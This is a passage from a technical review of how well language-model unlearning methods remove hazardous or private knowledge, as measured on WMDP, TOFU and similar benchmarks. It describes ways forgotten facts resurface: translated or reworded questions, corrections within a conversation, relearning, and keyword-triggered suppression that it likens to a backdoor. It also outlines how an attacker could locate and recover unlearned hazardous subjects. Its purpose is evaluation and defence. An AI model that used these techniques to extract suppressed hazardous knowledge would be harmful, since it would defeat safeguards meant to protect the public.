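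RMU held up much better. Pan and Wang attribute part of this to rigidity, since the Llama RMU model changed its answer only 18% of the time when told it was wrong, while the original model nearly always did. This rigidity explains the low scores in the fourth column but not those in the fifth, where the model had to change its answer. There RMU corrected 36.8% and 34.9% of its mistakes, barely above chance, and 34.6% and 33.1% on the cybersecurity questions. RMU therefore seems to have resisted this test better than the paper suggests, though a model with scrambled activations can also fail to use knowledge it still has.

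The methods also weren't applied at equal strength. Pan and Wang used RMU models released by other teams, which kept their MMLU scores within 3 points of the originals, and trained the gradient ascent and NPO models themselves. Raising the learning rate made second answers less accurate for all of them. At high learning rates, the models also almost never changed their answers, so they had mostly stopped responding to the user.

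### Questions at the end of a conversation

Pan and Wang also put a conversation before the test question. A simulated user asked the model five questions, told it after each answer whether it was right, and gave the correct answer if it was wrong. These questions came from either the forgotten subject or sociology, and were either multiple choice with four options or open-ended.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after each kind of conversation. The original models scored 67.3% (Llama) and 62.5% (Zephyr) with no conversation beforehand.

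| Model | No conversation | Forgotten subject, with options | Forgotten subject, open | Sociology, with options | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 26.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr, gradient difference | 25.5% | 32.9% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 26.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

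The recovery is much smaller than after a correction. The largest gain for any method on these questions was 10 points, for a version of NPO on Zephyr. But part of that gain came from sociology questions, which can't teach a model any biology, so that part must reflect knowledge the model still had. On Zephyr, sociology questions with options helped more than biology questions without them, and Pan and Wang conclude that matching the test's format matters more on this model than matching its subject. Replacing the conversation with five correctly answered examples had a larger effect when the formats matched, raising another NPO version on Zephyr from 24.9% to 37.9%.

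With RMU, accuracy on the forgotten subject instead fell after a conversation about it, which Pan and Wang count as stronger forgetting. Their general knowledge results suggest that the conversation had disabled the model, even on unrelated questions. After five questions on the forgotten subject, MMLU accuracy dropped from 55.2% to 23.0% for the Llama RMU model and from 54.3% to about 25% for the Zephyr model. After five multiple-choice sociology questions, the scores were 60.9% and 55.4%.

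*RA²* found the same weakness by putting WMDP text in front of general knowledge questions. The RMU model's written answers then scored 28 out of 100 for word overlap with the original model's answers, compared with 44 for the paper's own method. Without that text, both methods scored 49. Developers considering RMU should therefore test it by asking a few questions about the forgotten subject and then a harmless question in the same conversation.

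## Testing in other languages and scripts

A translated question has the same meaning as the original but shares almost none of its words, so it tests whether a model has forgotten a fact or only a particular wording of it. In September 2026, Skow and colleagues ran a test of this kind covering 174 language-script pairs, 101 of which involve languages with little text available for training.

They used three small multilingual models: Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They taught each model about the invented TOFU authors in a single language and repeated this for 27 languages, which gave 81 starting models. They then made each starting model forget a tenth of the authors in the language it had learned them in, in separate runs with SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU. Every run stopped at about the same level of forgetting in that language, under the 95% rule described earlier.

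### Changing the language of the question and the answer

If a model learned about Tamsin Oduya in English, a user can ask for her birthplace in three ways:

- ask in English and get the answer in English
- ask in French but request the answer in English ("Lisbon")
- ask in French and get the answer in French ("Lisbonne")

Learning the facts had raised the likelihood of the right answer by an average of 0.82 in the training language, 0.47 when only the question changed language and 0.09 when the question and answer both did. The models could apparently understand questions in a foreign language much better than they could answer in it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues found the same with Qwen2.5 7B in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026). After the model had learned the facts in English, telling it to reply in English raised its score on German questions by 61 points out of 100.

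The next table shows how much of this access unlearning removed. At 100%, residual access is zero.

| Method | Removed, same language | Removed, question changed | Removed, both changed | Access left in the worst language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% | 71.1% |
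| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% | 18.0% |

The three methods did about equally well when only the question changed language, but differed much more when the answer changed too. This makes sense for SimNPO and gradient difference, because their losses lower the probability of the word "Lisbon" itself, which is still the answer when a French question asks for a reply in English. RMU's performance dropped the most, possibly because its steering depends on particular tokens.

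Gradient difference's 110.5% is no better than 100%. If the original model gives "Lisbonne" a likelihood of 0.15, the retain-only model 0.05 and the unlearned model 0.04, removal is 0.11 ÷ 0.10, or 110%. The extra drop below the retain-only model must come from something other than forgetting, such as a weaker command of French. The models had gained so little in other languages that even a small general loss becomes a large percentage.

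Even so, gradient difference missed the 90% mark in 29% of the other languages. That was a smaller share than for the other two methods, and gradient difference also did better than they did in the worst language, though general damage to the model could explain part of its lead.

Unlearning sometimes left the most access to the facts in widely spoken languages. Among the 70 RMU models that Skow and colleagues checked for this, remaining access was highest in Russian for 27 and in English for another 10. No single language stood out for SimNPO or gradient difference. In 12 of the gradient difference models, access did not exceed the retain-only level in any other language, but nine of those were Llama models, which had learned the facts in the fewest other languages.

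RMU might do better with other settings. The team steered the same early layer in all three models, with a scale of 2. Steering a middle layer might help the unlearning carry over to translations.

### Changing the script or the phrasing

Hindi speakers often type their language in Roman letters. Skow and colleagues trained models to forget the answers to Hindi questions, with the questions written in Roman letters and the answers in native script. For one question about an invented author's genre, the likelihood of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was in native script.

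The model had probably learned the fact from questions in native script, since it gave the fact a much higher likelihood in that script before unlearning. Unlearning in Roman letters left this stronger association almost unchanged. But unlearning in native script also transferred poorly to Roman letters, so the original training doesn't fully explain the results.

The full experiment covered SimNPO and RMU on two model families. When the test question used the same script as the unlearning data, the likelihood of the answer fell by a further factor of about 400 with SimNPO and 4,000 with RMU. Every run trained for 100 steps, rather than until both methods had caused the same amount of forgetting, so the results don't show which method's forgetting depends more on the script.

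The team also ranked types of English rewording by how much access to the unlearned knowledge they still give after SimNPO. They compared pairs of rewordings of the same question and counted how often each type gave the right answer a higher likelihood than the other rewording did.

| Type of rewording | Comparisons won before unlearning | Comparisons won after SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb | 77.7% | 67.6% |
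| Information moved into or out of a subordinate clause | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Question turned into a command or statement | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Common synonym | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Synonym that fits the context | 53.0% | 45.7% |
| Information reorganized across clauses | 37.3% | 44.2% |
| One word swapped for a phrase, or the reverse | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Active and passive voice swapped | 38.8% | 43.0% |
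| Word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Changes of modal verb ranked first in all three model families, but the models already answered those wordings much better than the others before unlearning, and the lead shrank afterwards. The changes between the columns are more informative. Rewordings that restructure the sentence gained 4 to 7 points relative to the rest, while synonyms lost 5 to 7, so SimNPO seems to reach synonyms slightly better than new sentence structures. This evidence is thin because the modal verb and voice rows each have fewer than 30 questions.

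After unlearning, a model asked about an invented author from Baku still gave the right name a likelihood of 0.827 when the request began "Tell me" and 0.621 when the question began "What is". A test set that only swaps words for synonyms would miss some of the prompts that still elicit the name.

### Facts learned in several languages

Each model in the main test had learned the facts in only one language. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) instead taught Aya Expanse 8B facts about the TOFU authors in ten languages at once. They then made the model unlearn two of those authors in one language and tested it in all ten.

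They compared NPO with gradient difference, with and without an added KL penalty. The next table shows the typical probability of each token in the right answer, averaged over the ten choices of training language.

| Model | Forget facts, training language | Forget facts, other nine languages | Retain facts, training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Retain-only model | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
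| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gradient difference with KL | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

Forgetting spread to other languages much further with gradient difference than with NPO, but the methods were not equally strong. NPO had not finished forgetting even in the training language, while gradient difference had overshot the retain-only model and damaged the retain facts. Farashah and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all three methods.

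One study concludes that transfer between languages is largely independent of the unlearning method, because the patterns across language pairs were strongly correlated between methods (0.77 to 0.92). However, this correlation doesn't measure how much transfer each method produces. In the other nine languages, gradient difference closed about 41% of the gap to the retain-only model, while NPO closed about 10%.

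Both studies found that gradient difference carries over to other languages better than NPO or its close relative SimNPO. Skow and colleagues found this even after matching the methods on forgetting. The agreement is limited because both studies also found signs that gradient difference did general damage. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that plain gradient ascent in English or Japanese brought access close to zero in every language tested, but that such strong forgetting often reflected a broad loss of knowledge.

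The amount of transfer depends heavily on how many languages the model learned the facts in. When Skow and colleagues used models that had learned the facts in one language, SimNPO left 18% of the access in other languages. In models that had learned the same kind of facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, unlearning in English alone left 72% to 77% in the other five.

Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning in English transferred poorly to other languages when they used a refusal version of DPO. They taught Qwen2.5 7B the facts in English, Chinese and Russian, then unlearned them in English. The score fell by 93 points in English but by only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian. Unlearning in all three languages lowered each score by at least 85 points.

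A model has probably read about any famous person in many languages, so results from models that learned in only one language likely overstate how well unlearning works for real people.

### Related languages and shared scripts

Xiang and colleagues chose their five languages to separate language family from script. The clearest comparison uses four Qwen2.5 7B models, each of which learned the facts in one language and then unlearned them in English.

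| Language in which the model learned the facts | Shares with English | Score before | Points lost after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Family and script | 90 | 41 |
| Turkish | Script | 99 | 55 |
| Russian | Family | 95 | 10 |
| Chinese | Neither | 82 | 0 |

They conclude that both language family and script matter, but script seems to matter much more in this comparison. They also argue that unlearning in languages with a lot of pretraining text, such as English and Chinese, spreads forgetting further. This holds for English but hardly for Chinese. Unlearning in Chinese lowered the score of the model that had learned in English by only 7 points, less than unlearning in German, Russian or Turkish did.

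Most of their results use DPO, but they report the same general pattern for gradient ascent and NPO. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar pattern for Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. Forgetting often transfers between related languages, but it weakens across scripts and depends on the direction of transfer.

Farashah and colleagues found that, of the linguistic distances they tested, similarity in sentence structure best predicted transfer between languages, but the correlation was modest (0.35 to 0.40). Transfer also depended on direction. With the KL version of gradient difference, unlearning in Russian cut the probability of the English answers to 20% of its original value, while unlearning in English cut the probability of the Russian answers only to 38%.

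Farashah and colleagues report that Choi, Min and Choo (2024) found that unlearning information in one language can leave it exposed in languages with little training text. Lu and Koehn (2025) found that false information taught in one language spreads to others, and that standard unlearning in English does not undo this. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Lu and Koehn also saw performance fall in unrelated languages.

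Choi and colleagues proposed LingTea, a method that changes the retain part of the objective for multilingual use. In *μ²-Bench* (2026), it ranked first on 58 of 84 measurements in the languages used for unlearning and on 72 of 84 in the other languages. It was the only method in that test designed for several languages, so the result is of little help in comparing the standard objectives.

Even when forgetting carries over to another language, the knowledge may only be suppressed. Xiang and colleagues unlearned a different set of authors in English and recorded how this shifted the model's activations. Subtracting that shift from the activations of the original unlearned model restored about 50% of the lost knowledge on Qwen and 90% on Gemma 2 9B, with some recovery in every language. Random shifts restored much less. The recovery figures are upper estimates because the team used the forgotten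 facts to tune how strongly to subtract the shift.

### Choosing which languages to unlearn in

Unlearning in every language reduces leakage, but it takes more resources and has side effects. Skow and colleagues used SimNPO on models that had learned the facts in six languages. After unlearning in English alone, 55% of answers still gave away the whole fact. Unlearning in the best three languages reduced this to 20%, and unlearning in all six reduced it to 14%, but gibberish answers became more common as more languages were added.

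COVER is a method for choosing a few training languages from which forgetting should spread to the rest. It chooses them using harmless retain questions in all the languages, so a developer doesn't have to translate the forget set before choosing.

1. For each pair of languages, compare the model's activations on a question with its activations on the translation. Then subtract the similarity to the closest unrelated question in the other language. If the translation scores 0.90 and the closest unrelated question 0.80, the margin is 0.10.
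2. For a candidate set of training languages, give each remaining language the largest margin that any language in the set has with it.
3. Score the set on these margins. The simple version takes their average, while the full version uses six summary statistics of the margins, weighted to fit the results of past unlearning runs.

When COVER chose three of the six languages for training, residual access in the other three was 8% to 27% lower than the average across all 20 possible choices. For Tiny Aya on one forget set, it was about 29% instead of 39%. The full version of COVER chose the same languages as the simple version for Tiny Aya and Qwen, so the extra statistics seem to add little for those models.

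Choosing languages one at a time can work less well, because the three languages that do best individually may all cover the same other languages. On Llama, 32% of answers still gave away the whole fact with the three best individual languages, against 26% with COVER's choice. On Qwen, leakage was the same for both choices.

The number of training languages mattered more than which languages were chosen. In one set of Qwen runs, training on three languages instead of one lowered average residual access from 82% to 37%. Over five repeated runs with three languages, residual access was 34% for the best choice of languages, 42% for the average choice and 53% for the worst.

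Even the best three languages, chosen with hindsight, left between 20% and 46% access across the nine combinations of model and language set. With COVER's choices, about a quarter of answers still contained the whole fact, and about half contained at least part of it. All these runs used SimNPO, so it is unclear how much COVER would help gradient difference, which needed less help in the main test, or RMU, which needed more.

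The gains were also smaller on real documents. Skow and colleagues tested news articles with human translations. COVER reduced residual access in the remaining languages by 6% on Tiny Aya and 3% on Qwen when the prompt came from the start of an article, and by 2% and 1% when it came from the middle.

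## Telling removal from keyword-triggered suppression

A model that fails every question about the Challenger disaster may have lost the facts, or it may have learned to fail whenever a prompt contains the word "Challenger". Most tests can't distinguish these explanations, because their forget questions nearly always contain the topic word and their general knowledge questions almost never do.

A keyword trigger is a learned association that makes a model refuse or produce gibberish when certain tokens appear, whether or not the prompt calls for the unlearned knowledge. The model still reveals the fact when a question leaves out those tokens, and it gives bad answers to harmless questions that include them. RMU's leaks on indirect questions and the script-dependent forgetting in Hindi both suggest that some unlearning works this way.

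### Separating the word from the fact

To detect a keyword trigger, a developer needs four kinds of question, one for each combination of whether the question contains the topic word and whether it asks for the forget fact.

| | Asks for a forget fact | Asks for something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic word present** | How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart? | Which carmaker sells a muscle car named Challenger? |
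| **Topic word absent** | How many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 happen? | In what year did Julius Caesar die? |

Removal, keyword-triggered suppression and general damage to the model would each produce a different pattern of replies. A reply is normal if the original model would also have given it, even if it is wrong.

| Explanation | Word and fact | Fact without the word | Word without the fact | Neither |
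|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Fact missing | Fact missing | Normal | Normal |
| Keyword trigger | Fact missing | Fact given | Refusal or gibberish | Normal |
| General damage | Fact missing | Fact missing | Poor | Poor |

Removal and a keyword trigger give the same results on questions that combine the word with the fact and on questions that contain neither, and most benchmarks include only these two kinds. The results differ in the two middle columns, where questions contain only the word or only the fact. A damaged model can also have a trigger, in which case its answers to harmless questions get worse when the questions contain the word.

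The test cannot distinguish removal from suppression triggered by a question's meaning rather than by keywords, because both would produce the same pattern. Only further training or examining the weights can reveal this kind of suppression.

The number of harmless questions also matters. A model that answers ten out of ten normally could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all ten (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Sixty normal answers out of sixty would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 5%.

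### Ten harmless questions about "Challenger"

The ten harmless "Challenger" questions that drew a stray "No" from JensUn are a test of this kind. Peleg and colleagues put them to the Llama models trained only on direct questions about the disaster, then repeated each question with "challenger" in lower case. One question asks which Royal Navy ship gave Challenger Deep its name, and another asks which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

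The table also gives accuracy on a wider set of harmless questions that contain words from the forget set, and on general knowledge.

| Method | Replies to the ten questions | Harmless questions with forget words | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 70% | 86% |
| Gradient difference | Repetitive or incoherent, in upper and lower case | 42% | 64% |
| JensUn | "No" in six, and in two in lower case | 64% | 88% |
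| NPO | Rarely gibberish, but two bring up the disaster | 58% | 85% |
| PDU | Fluent, sometimes wrong | 64% | 87% |
| RMU | Gibberish in all ten, plausible in lower case | 56% | 84% |
| JensUn++ | Fluent, no refusals | 70% | 87% |

RMU shows every sign of a keyword trigger. The RMU model blocked direct questions, revealed most of the facts when questions left out the name, and kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Asked about the Challenger muscle car, it produced text such as "in the year in the year". When the question had "challenger" in lower case, it answered "Dodge", which is correct and better than the original model's "Chrysler". Tokenizers usually give the capitalized and lower-case forms different tokens, and RMU disrupted the model's output on the capitalized one.

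The lower-case questions need their own baseline. The original model knew that Challenger Deep was named after HMS Challenger, but it answered "Trieste" when "Challenger" was in lower case. JensUn++ also answered "Trieste", matching the original model's mistake, as it should.

JensUn has a weaker trigger, which can produce obvious nonsense but also false statements that a check for gibberish would miss. It was trained to refuse with "No idea", and when asked about the ship it replied, "No name, it was named after the lowest point in the ocean."

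The model trained with gradient difference replied just as incoherently to uppercase prompts as to lowercase ones, and its general knowledge score had fallen by 22 points, so general damage explains its replies better than a keyword trigger does.

In two replies, the word led the NPO model to bring up the disaster when nobody had asked about it, which is the opposite of suppression. The model also revealed nearly all the facts in response to reverse questions, so it clearly still linked the word to the event.

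PDU's normal replies are weak evidence in its favor, because the model had forgotten little and leaked 92% of the facts when asked in every form.

JensUn++ came closest to the pattern for removal, but it also refused questions about the shuttle itself. It seems to refuse questions on the general subject of the shuttle, which is narrower than all uses of the word but broader than the 25 forget facts. A developer should therefore test with questions about close neighbors of the forget facts as well as unrelated uses of the word.

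A keyword trigger could form because every forget question named Challenger, while the retain questions covered other space missions and never named it. A model could therefore have fit the training data perfectly by reacting to the word alone.

Peleg and colleagues call it essential to counter this suppression by adding harmless uses of the word to the retain set, but their own ablation gives this little support. JensUn++ scored 62% on harmless questions containing forget words when such questions were in its training data, and 68% when they weren't. They suggest that the extra questions didn't help because the retain questions about the shuttle already contained the word. JensUn++ also had no keyword-triggered suppression without the extra questions, so the ablation doesn't show whether they would help RMU or JensUn.

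### Unlearning as an accidental backdoor

The paper on random perturbations by Dang and colleagues offers a general explanation for such triggers. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to a model's training data, each pairing a trigger with an output the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

Unlearning has the same structure as a backdoor attack. The forget set acts as the poisoned data, its words as the triggers, and the replacement target, such as RMU's random vector, as the attacker's output. The retain set supplies the clean examples. Unlike in an attack, nobody plants a trigger on purpose, and the model gains no new harmful ability. But the loss trains the model to produce the target whenever forget text appears, and no term in it covers harmless questions that contain a forget word.

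The mathematical part of the argument concerns what such a word does to the output. Suppose that it shifts the model's activation by a small random amount ε, with variance η in every direction. If J holds the slopes of the output with respect to the activation, then to a first approximation

change in output = Jᵀε

This change is also random, with mean zero and covariance ηJᵀJ. Doubling the shift therefore doubles the typical error in the output.

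The assumption of a small shift again fits RMU badly, but the paper's prediction still held. When Dang and colleagues fixed the steered layer and raised RMU's scale c, accuracy tended to fall on harmless questions that contained a forget word. Later layers need a larger scale, so steering them to reach more paraphrases may also make forget words a stronger trigger.

### One forget word in a harmless question

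To measure the effect, Dang and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each of a set of MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. An anatomy question about a damaged facial nerve, for example, would offer three normal options and the name of a virus. The right answer stays the same, and the question gets slightly easier because one option is now obviously wrong.

The table shows Zephyr 7B's accuracy in percentages. "KL" and "MSE" are two retain terms, which penalize departures from the original model's predictions in different ways. The last column shows the effect of the paper's remedy, random noise augmentation.

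| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with a forget word | The same, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | – |
| RMU | 28.2 | 56.8 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 56.6 |
| NPO, KL | 27.2 | 55.8 | 29.4 | 48.0 |
| NPO, MSE | 26.2 | 56.2 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| DPO, KL | 27.1 | 53.7 | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| DPO, MSE | 25.9 | 53.5 | 24.9 | 56.0 |
| SimNPO, KL | 26.8 | 55.9 | 33.3 | 41.9 |
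| SimNPO, MSE | 27.1 | 55.9 | 31.2 | 52.5 |

The original model's accuracy rose slightly, as expected, while every unlearned model's fell. The paper reports an average loss of 23% of the original accuracy for steering methods and 43% for NPO, DPO and SimNPO. DPO with MSE dropped to 24.9%, about chance, and NPO with KL fell to 29.4%. On the standard tests, all eight unlearned models had looked successful, with WMDP scores near chance and MMLU scores within 5 points of the original.

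Those similar scores also make the comparison fairer than most, because differences in unlearning strength can't easily explain the gaps. The choice of retain term mattered about as much as the forget loss. NPO held up better with MSE, and DPO with KL, which suggests that neither term is a reliable defense.

RMU did better here than the preference methods, yet it was the only method to produce gibberish on all ten "Challenger" questions. Several differences between the tests could explain this. "Challenger" appeared in every forget question, while "SARS-CoV-2" is one term among many in a large collection of papers. Dang and colleagues also ran every preference method with b at 0.1, which keeps NPO close to gradient ascent. They scored answer letters, while Peleg and colleagues read written replies, and Pan and Wang's results suggest that a disturbed model may fall back on a single letter.

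### Training with noise

Random noise augmentation changes only the retain part of the training.

1. Run retain text through the frozen copy of the original model.
2. At one layer, add a small random vector to the activations. The noise has variance ν.
3. Use the resulting activations (for steering methods) or predictions (for the others) as the retain target.

The forget loss is unchanged. The noise is supposed to blur the boundary between retain text and forget text inside the model, so that a single forget word no longer makes the model treat a harmless question as forget text. The method adds no extra passes through the model.

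Adding noise restored, on average, 66% of the accuracy lost to steering methods and 52% of the accuracy lost to preference methods, while reducing forgetting on WMDP by at most about 3 points. The accuracy gains ranged from 3 points for NPO with MSE to 31 points for DPO with MSE. The team searched for the best noise level for each method, and too much noise made the models worse.

Weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, usually helped less than the noise. Dropout raised the score of NPO with MSE from 43.2 to 58.7, but the WMDP score also rose, to 51.9, so the model had hardly unlearned anything. Weight decay did better than the noise on SimNPO with KL (45.4 against 41.9).

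The paper also derives a guarantee. The chance that the treated model cancels the effect of the forget word is approximately

1/2 − (1/π) × arctan(√(η/ν) ÷ (1 + s))

Here s is the steepness of the loss when the question contains the word, divided by its steepness when the question doesn't. If the noise is as strong as the word's own effect (η = ν) and s is 1, the chance is 0.35. If the variance of the noise is four times as large, the chance is 0.42. The chance can never exceed one half, so the experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

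Dang and colleagues say that the remedy leaves the forgetting mechanism unchanged. When they trained the models on forget text again, the treated models regained the forgotten knowledge faster than the untreated ones.

### How few examples and keywords are enough

If unlearning works through a few words, it shouldn't need many documents. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, using RMU and NPO on WMDP and MUSE. Their main example used RMU to unlearn biology from Zephyr 7B with random samples of 1%, 5% and 10% of the forget set, and averaged the results over five draws of each size.

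With 5% of the documents and more passes through them, RMU unlearned almost as much as with the full set, and MMLU accuracy was no worse. Even 1% was enough after more than 70 passes. Seventy passes over 1% of the data equal 0.7 of a pass over all of it, so using the small sample takes far fewer documents but almost as much training. Choosing the documents more carefully gave the same overall result as choosing them at random.

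Pal and colleagues extracted keywords from the forget set and found that these alone contribute much of the forgetting. They conclude that a small set of influential tokens drives current unlearning. A more favorable explanation of the result could be that a few documents are enough to make a model lose a whole field, which would be excellent generalization.

WMDP can't distinguish removal from keyword-triggered suppression. Its questions share much of their vocabulary with the forget documents, so a model that reacts to that vocabulary would fail them but still pass MMLU, whose questions rarely contain those terms. The "SARS-CoV-2" test helps distinguish the two explanations for the same method, model and benchmark. Its results favor keyword-triggered suppression, although RMU's drop from 56.8 to 47.3 shows that the word disrupts only some answers.

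Pal and colleagues also found that models unlearned from small samples resisted jailbreak prompts about as well as the others, but might be easier to retrain. A developer who can't find every document about a topic may be reassured that unlearning needs so little data, but this ease is also a reason to doubt a good score on these benchmarks.

### Retraining on harmless data

Relearning means training the model further after unlearning to see whether the forgotten facts return. If the new training data contains those facts, the model may be learning them again, but if they return after training on text that doesn't contain them, they were almost certainly still in its weights.

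Peleg and colleagues used the harmless option. They unlearned all four SUITE topics at once, then trained each model normally on the same retain questions it had seen during unlearning. They did this for ten epochs, at a learning rate at least as high as any used in unlearning, until every model answered more than 90% of those questions correctly. Each table cell gives the leak rate before and after this training, and one point is one fact out of 100.

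| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| Gradient difference | 38% → 62% | 36% → 53% | 53% → 57% |
| NPO | 35% → 51% | 62% → 54% | 43% → 39% |
| PDU | 62% → 66% | 64% → 71% | 38% → 62% |
| JensUn | 8% → 18% | 20% → 45% | 4% → 20% |
| JensUn++ | 8% → 11% | 0% → 23% | 10% → 12% |

On Llama, gradient difference had blocked 57 of the 95 facts that the original model revealed, and relearning brought back a net 24 of them. It brought back 16 of 60 for NPO, 10 of 87 for JensUn and 3 of 87 for JensUn++. Only 4 came back for PDU, but PDU had blocked just 33.

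The test was also milder for some methods than for others. The NPO and PDU models on Llama had already learned about 94% of the retain answers during unlearning, so the extra training had little left to change. JensUn++ knew 47% before the extra training, close to the original model's 44%, and 98% after it. The extra training therefore changed JensUn++ more than NPO and PDU, but JensUn++ still leaked the least.

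After unlearning with JensUn++, Ministral leaked none of the 100 facts, although the team asked about each one roughly 90 times. Relearning on harmless questions then brought out 23 of them, 21 through direct or indirect questions, so the model had retained knowledge despite its perfect score. Ministral's learning rate was five times lower than Llama's, so a higher learning rate doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

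Relearning doesn't always raise the leak rate. With NPO, the rate fell by 8 points on Ministral and by 4 on Qwen. Further training can also disturb old knowledge, and some of these changes may be due to chance, since the table gives only one run for each.

A further experiment on the Challenger topic shows that the leak rate can reveal little about how much knowledge a model retains. Before relearning, the number of facts leaked by three versions of JensUn++ differed by at most two. The full version leaked none before relearning and 16% after. A version without gradient balancing, trained at a higher learning rate, also leaked none before but 44% after. The version whose refusal didn't begin with "Unfortunately" went from 8% to 48%.

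Later unlearning requests can have the same effect by accident. The JensUn version of Llama leaked none of the facts about the Challenger disaster after unlearning that topic alone, but it leaked 24% of them after unlearning three more topics. JensUn++ still leaked none at the end of the sequence.

### Retraining on other forgotten facts

A stricter test uses part of the forgotten material to recover the rest. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) trained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning had targeted, then tested them on other targeted facts that can't be inferred from the first set. For knowledge from a model's original training, this recovered 88% of the accuracy before unlearning.

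The design rules out the objection that relearning just teaches the facts again. It also resembles a realistic attack, since someone who wants hazardous knowledge from a model probably has some of it already. Deeb and Roger add that unlearning can look more robust than it is when the model learned the facts in a later round of training. This is a reason for caution with TOFU, because models learn about its invented authors that way.

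Dang and colleagues found the same kind of recovery across subjects. They retrained unlearned models on between 5 and 1,000 samples from the WMDP cybersecurity forget set, which contains code from GitHub. Accuracy recovered on both the cybersecurity and the biology questions. Training on the biology samples likewise restored cybersecurity knowledge. GitHub code can hardly teach a model virology, so the biology knowledge must have survived unlearning. The recovery also suggests that one shared mechanism was suppressing both subjects.

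PISCES also resisted retraining better than most of its rivals, as did Guo and colleagues' edits to the fact-lookup layers. Neither result comes from the same test as the JensUn++ figures, so the methods can't be ranked against each other.

### Looking for the knowledge in the weights

Relearning can prove that knowledge has survived, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is gone, because a different dataset or a longer run might still bring it back. *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong et al., 2024) examines the weights directly.

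Hong and colleagues studied the output vectors of MLP neurons, which PISCES also edits. Multiplying such a vector by the matrix that turns activations into logits shows which tokens it makes more likely. If the top tokens all belong to one subject, such as the Harry Potter books, the vector probably stores something about it. Hong and colleagues collected hundreds of these concept vectors from two open models, ran existing unlearning methods and checked how much the vectors had changed.

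The methods hardly changed the vectors, even where they altered the models' answers. They mostly kept the vectors from having an effect while the model was running. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which supports the view that the vectors matter.

An intact vector is good evidence of suppression, but a changed vector is weaker evidence of removal, since the model may store the same knowledge elsewhere. The method works best for subjects with a recognizable vocabulary. It would be little help in checking whether a model still links Tamsin Oduya to Lisbon, because a vector that promotes "Lisbon" should survive even if that link is removed.

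### When users can only query the model

Most of this evidence depends on access to the weights. A company that serves a model through an interface can reasonably argue that its users can't retrain the model or inspect its neurons, so it doesn't matter to them whether the knowledge remains in the model.

The reply is fairly strong when suppression follows the meaning of a question. After the models unlearned all four SUITE topics together, disguised questions, including some in French and Spanish, raised the leak rate of JensUn++ by at most 2 points on any of the three models. A user limited to such questions would learn almost nothing more, even from the Ministral model that later revealed 23 facts.

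It is much weaker for a keyword trigger. An ordinary user can get past one unintentionally by describing the event instead of naming it. The "SARS-CoV-2" test also assumes a user who sees only inputs and outputs. That user gets worse answers after mentioning a forget word by accident. Some suppression also fails within a conversation. In Pan and Wang's test, a Llama model unlearned with gradient difference corrected two-thirds of its wrong answers when told they were wrong.

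Outsiders may also be able to tell that a model has undergone unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained simple classifiers to distinguish the outputs of original models from those of versions unlearned with RMU or NPO. They used four models, from Zephyr 7B to Yi 34B, and both WMDP and general knowledge prompts. The classifiers could be right more than 90% of the time on prompts unrelated to the forgotten subject, and larger models were easier to detect.

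The threat is narrower than that figure suggests. The classifiers did substantially better with the model's final internal activations than with its text, and a user of a closed service sees only the text. They were also trained on outputs from both the original and the unlearned version, which an outsider may not have. Knowing that a developer has unlearned something doesn't reveal what it was, but an attacker could find the subject by looking for questions that produce gibberish, then concentrate on it. When Chen and colleagues asked the RMU version of Yi 34B about a plague attack, it produced disconnected words, but it answered a question about clustering algorithms clearly.

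The reply also fails when a service lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data. A customer who trains on harmless questions is doing much the same as Peleg and colleagues did in their relearning test, and could restore forgotten facts without knowing the model ever had them. A company that offers fine-tuning should therefore measure leak rates before and after a typical customer's training run.

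## Why the ranking of methods changes between benchmarks

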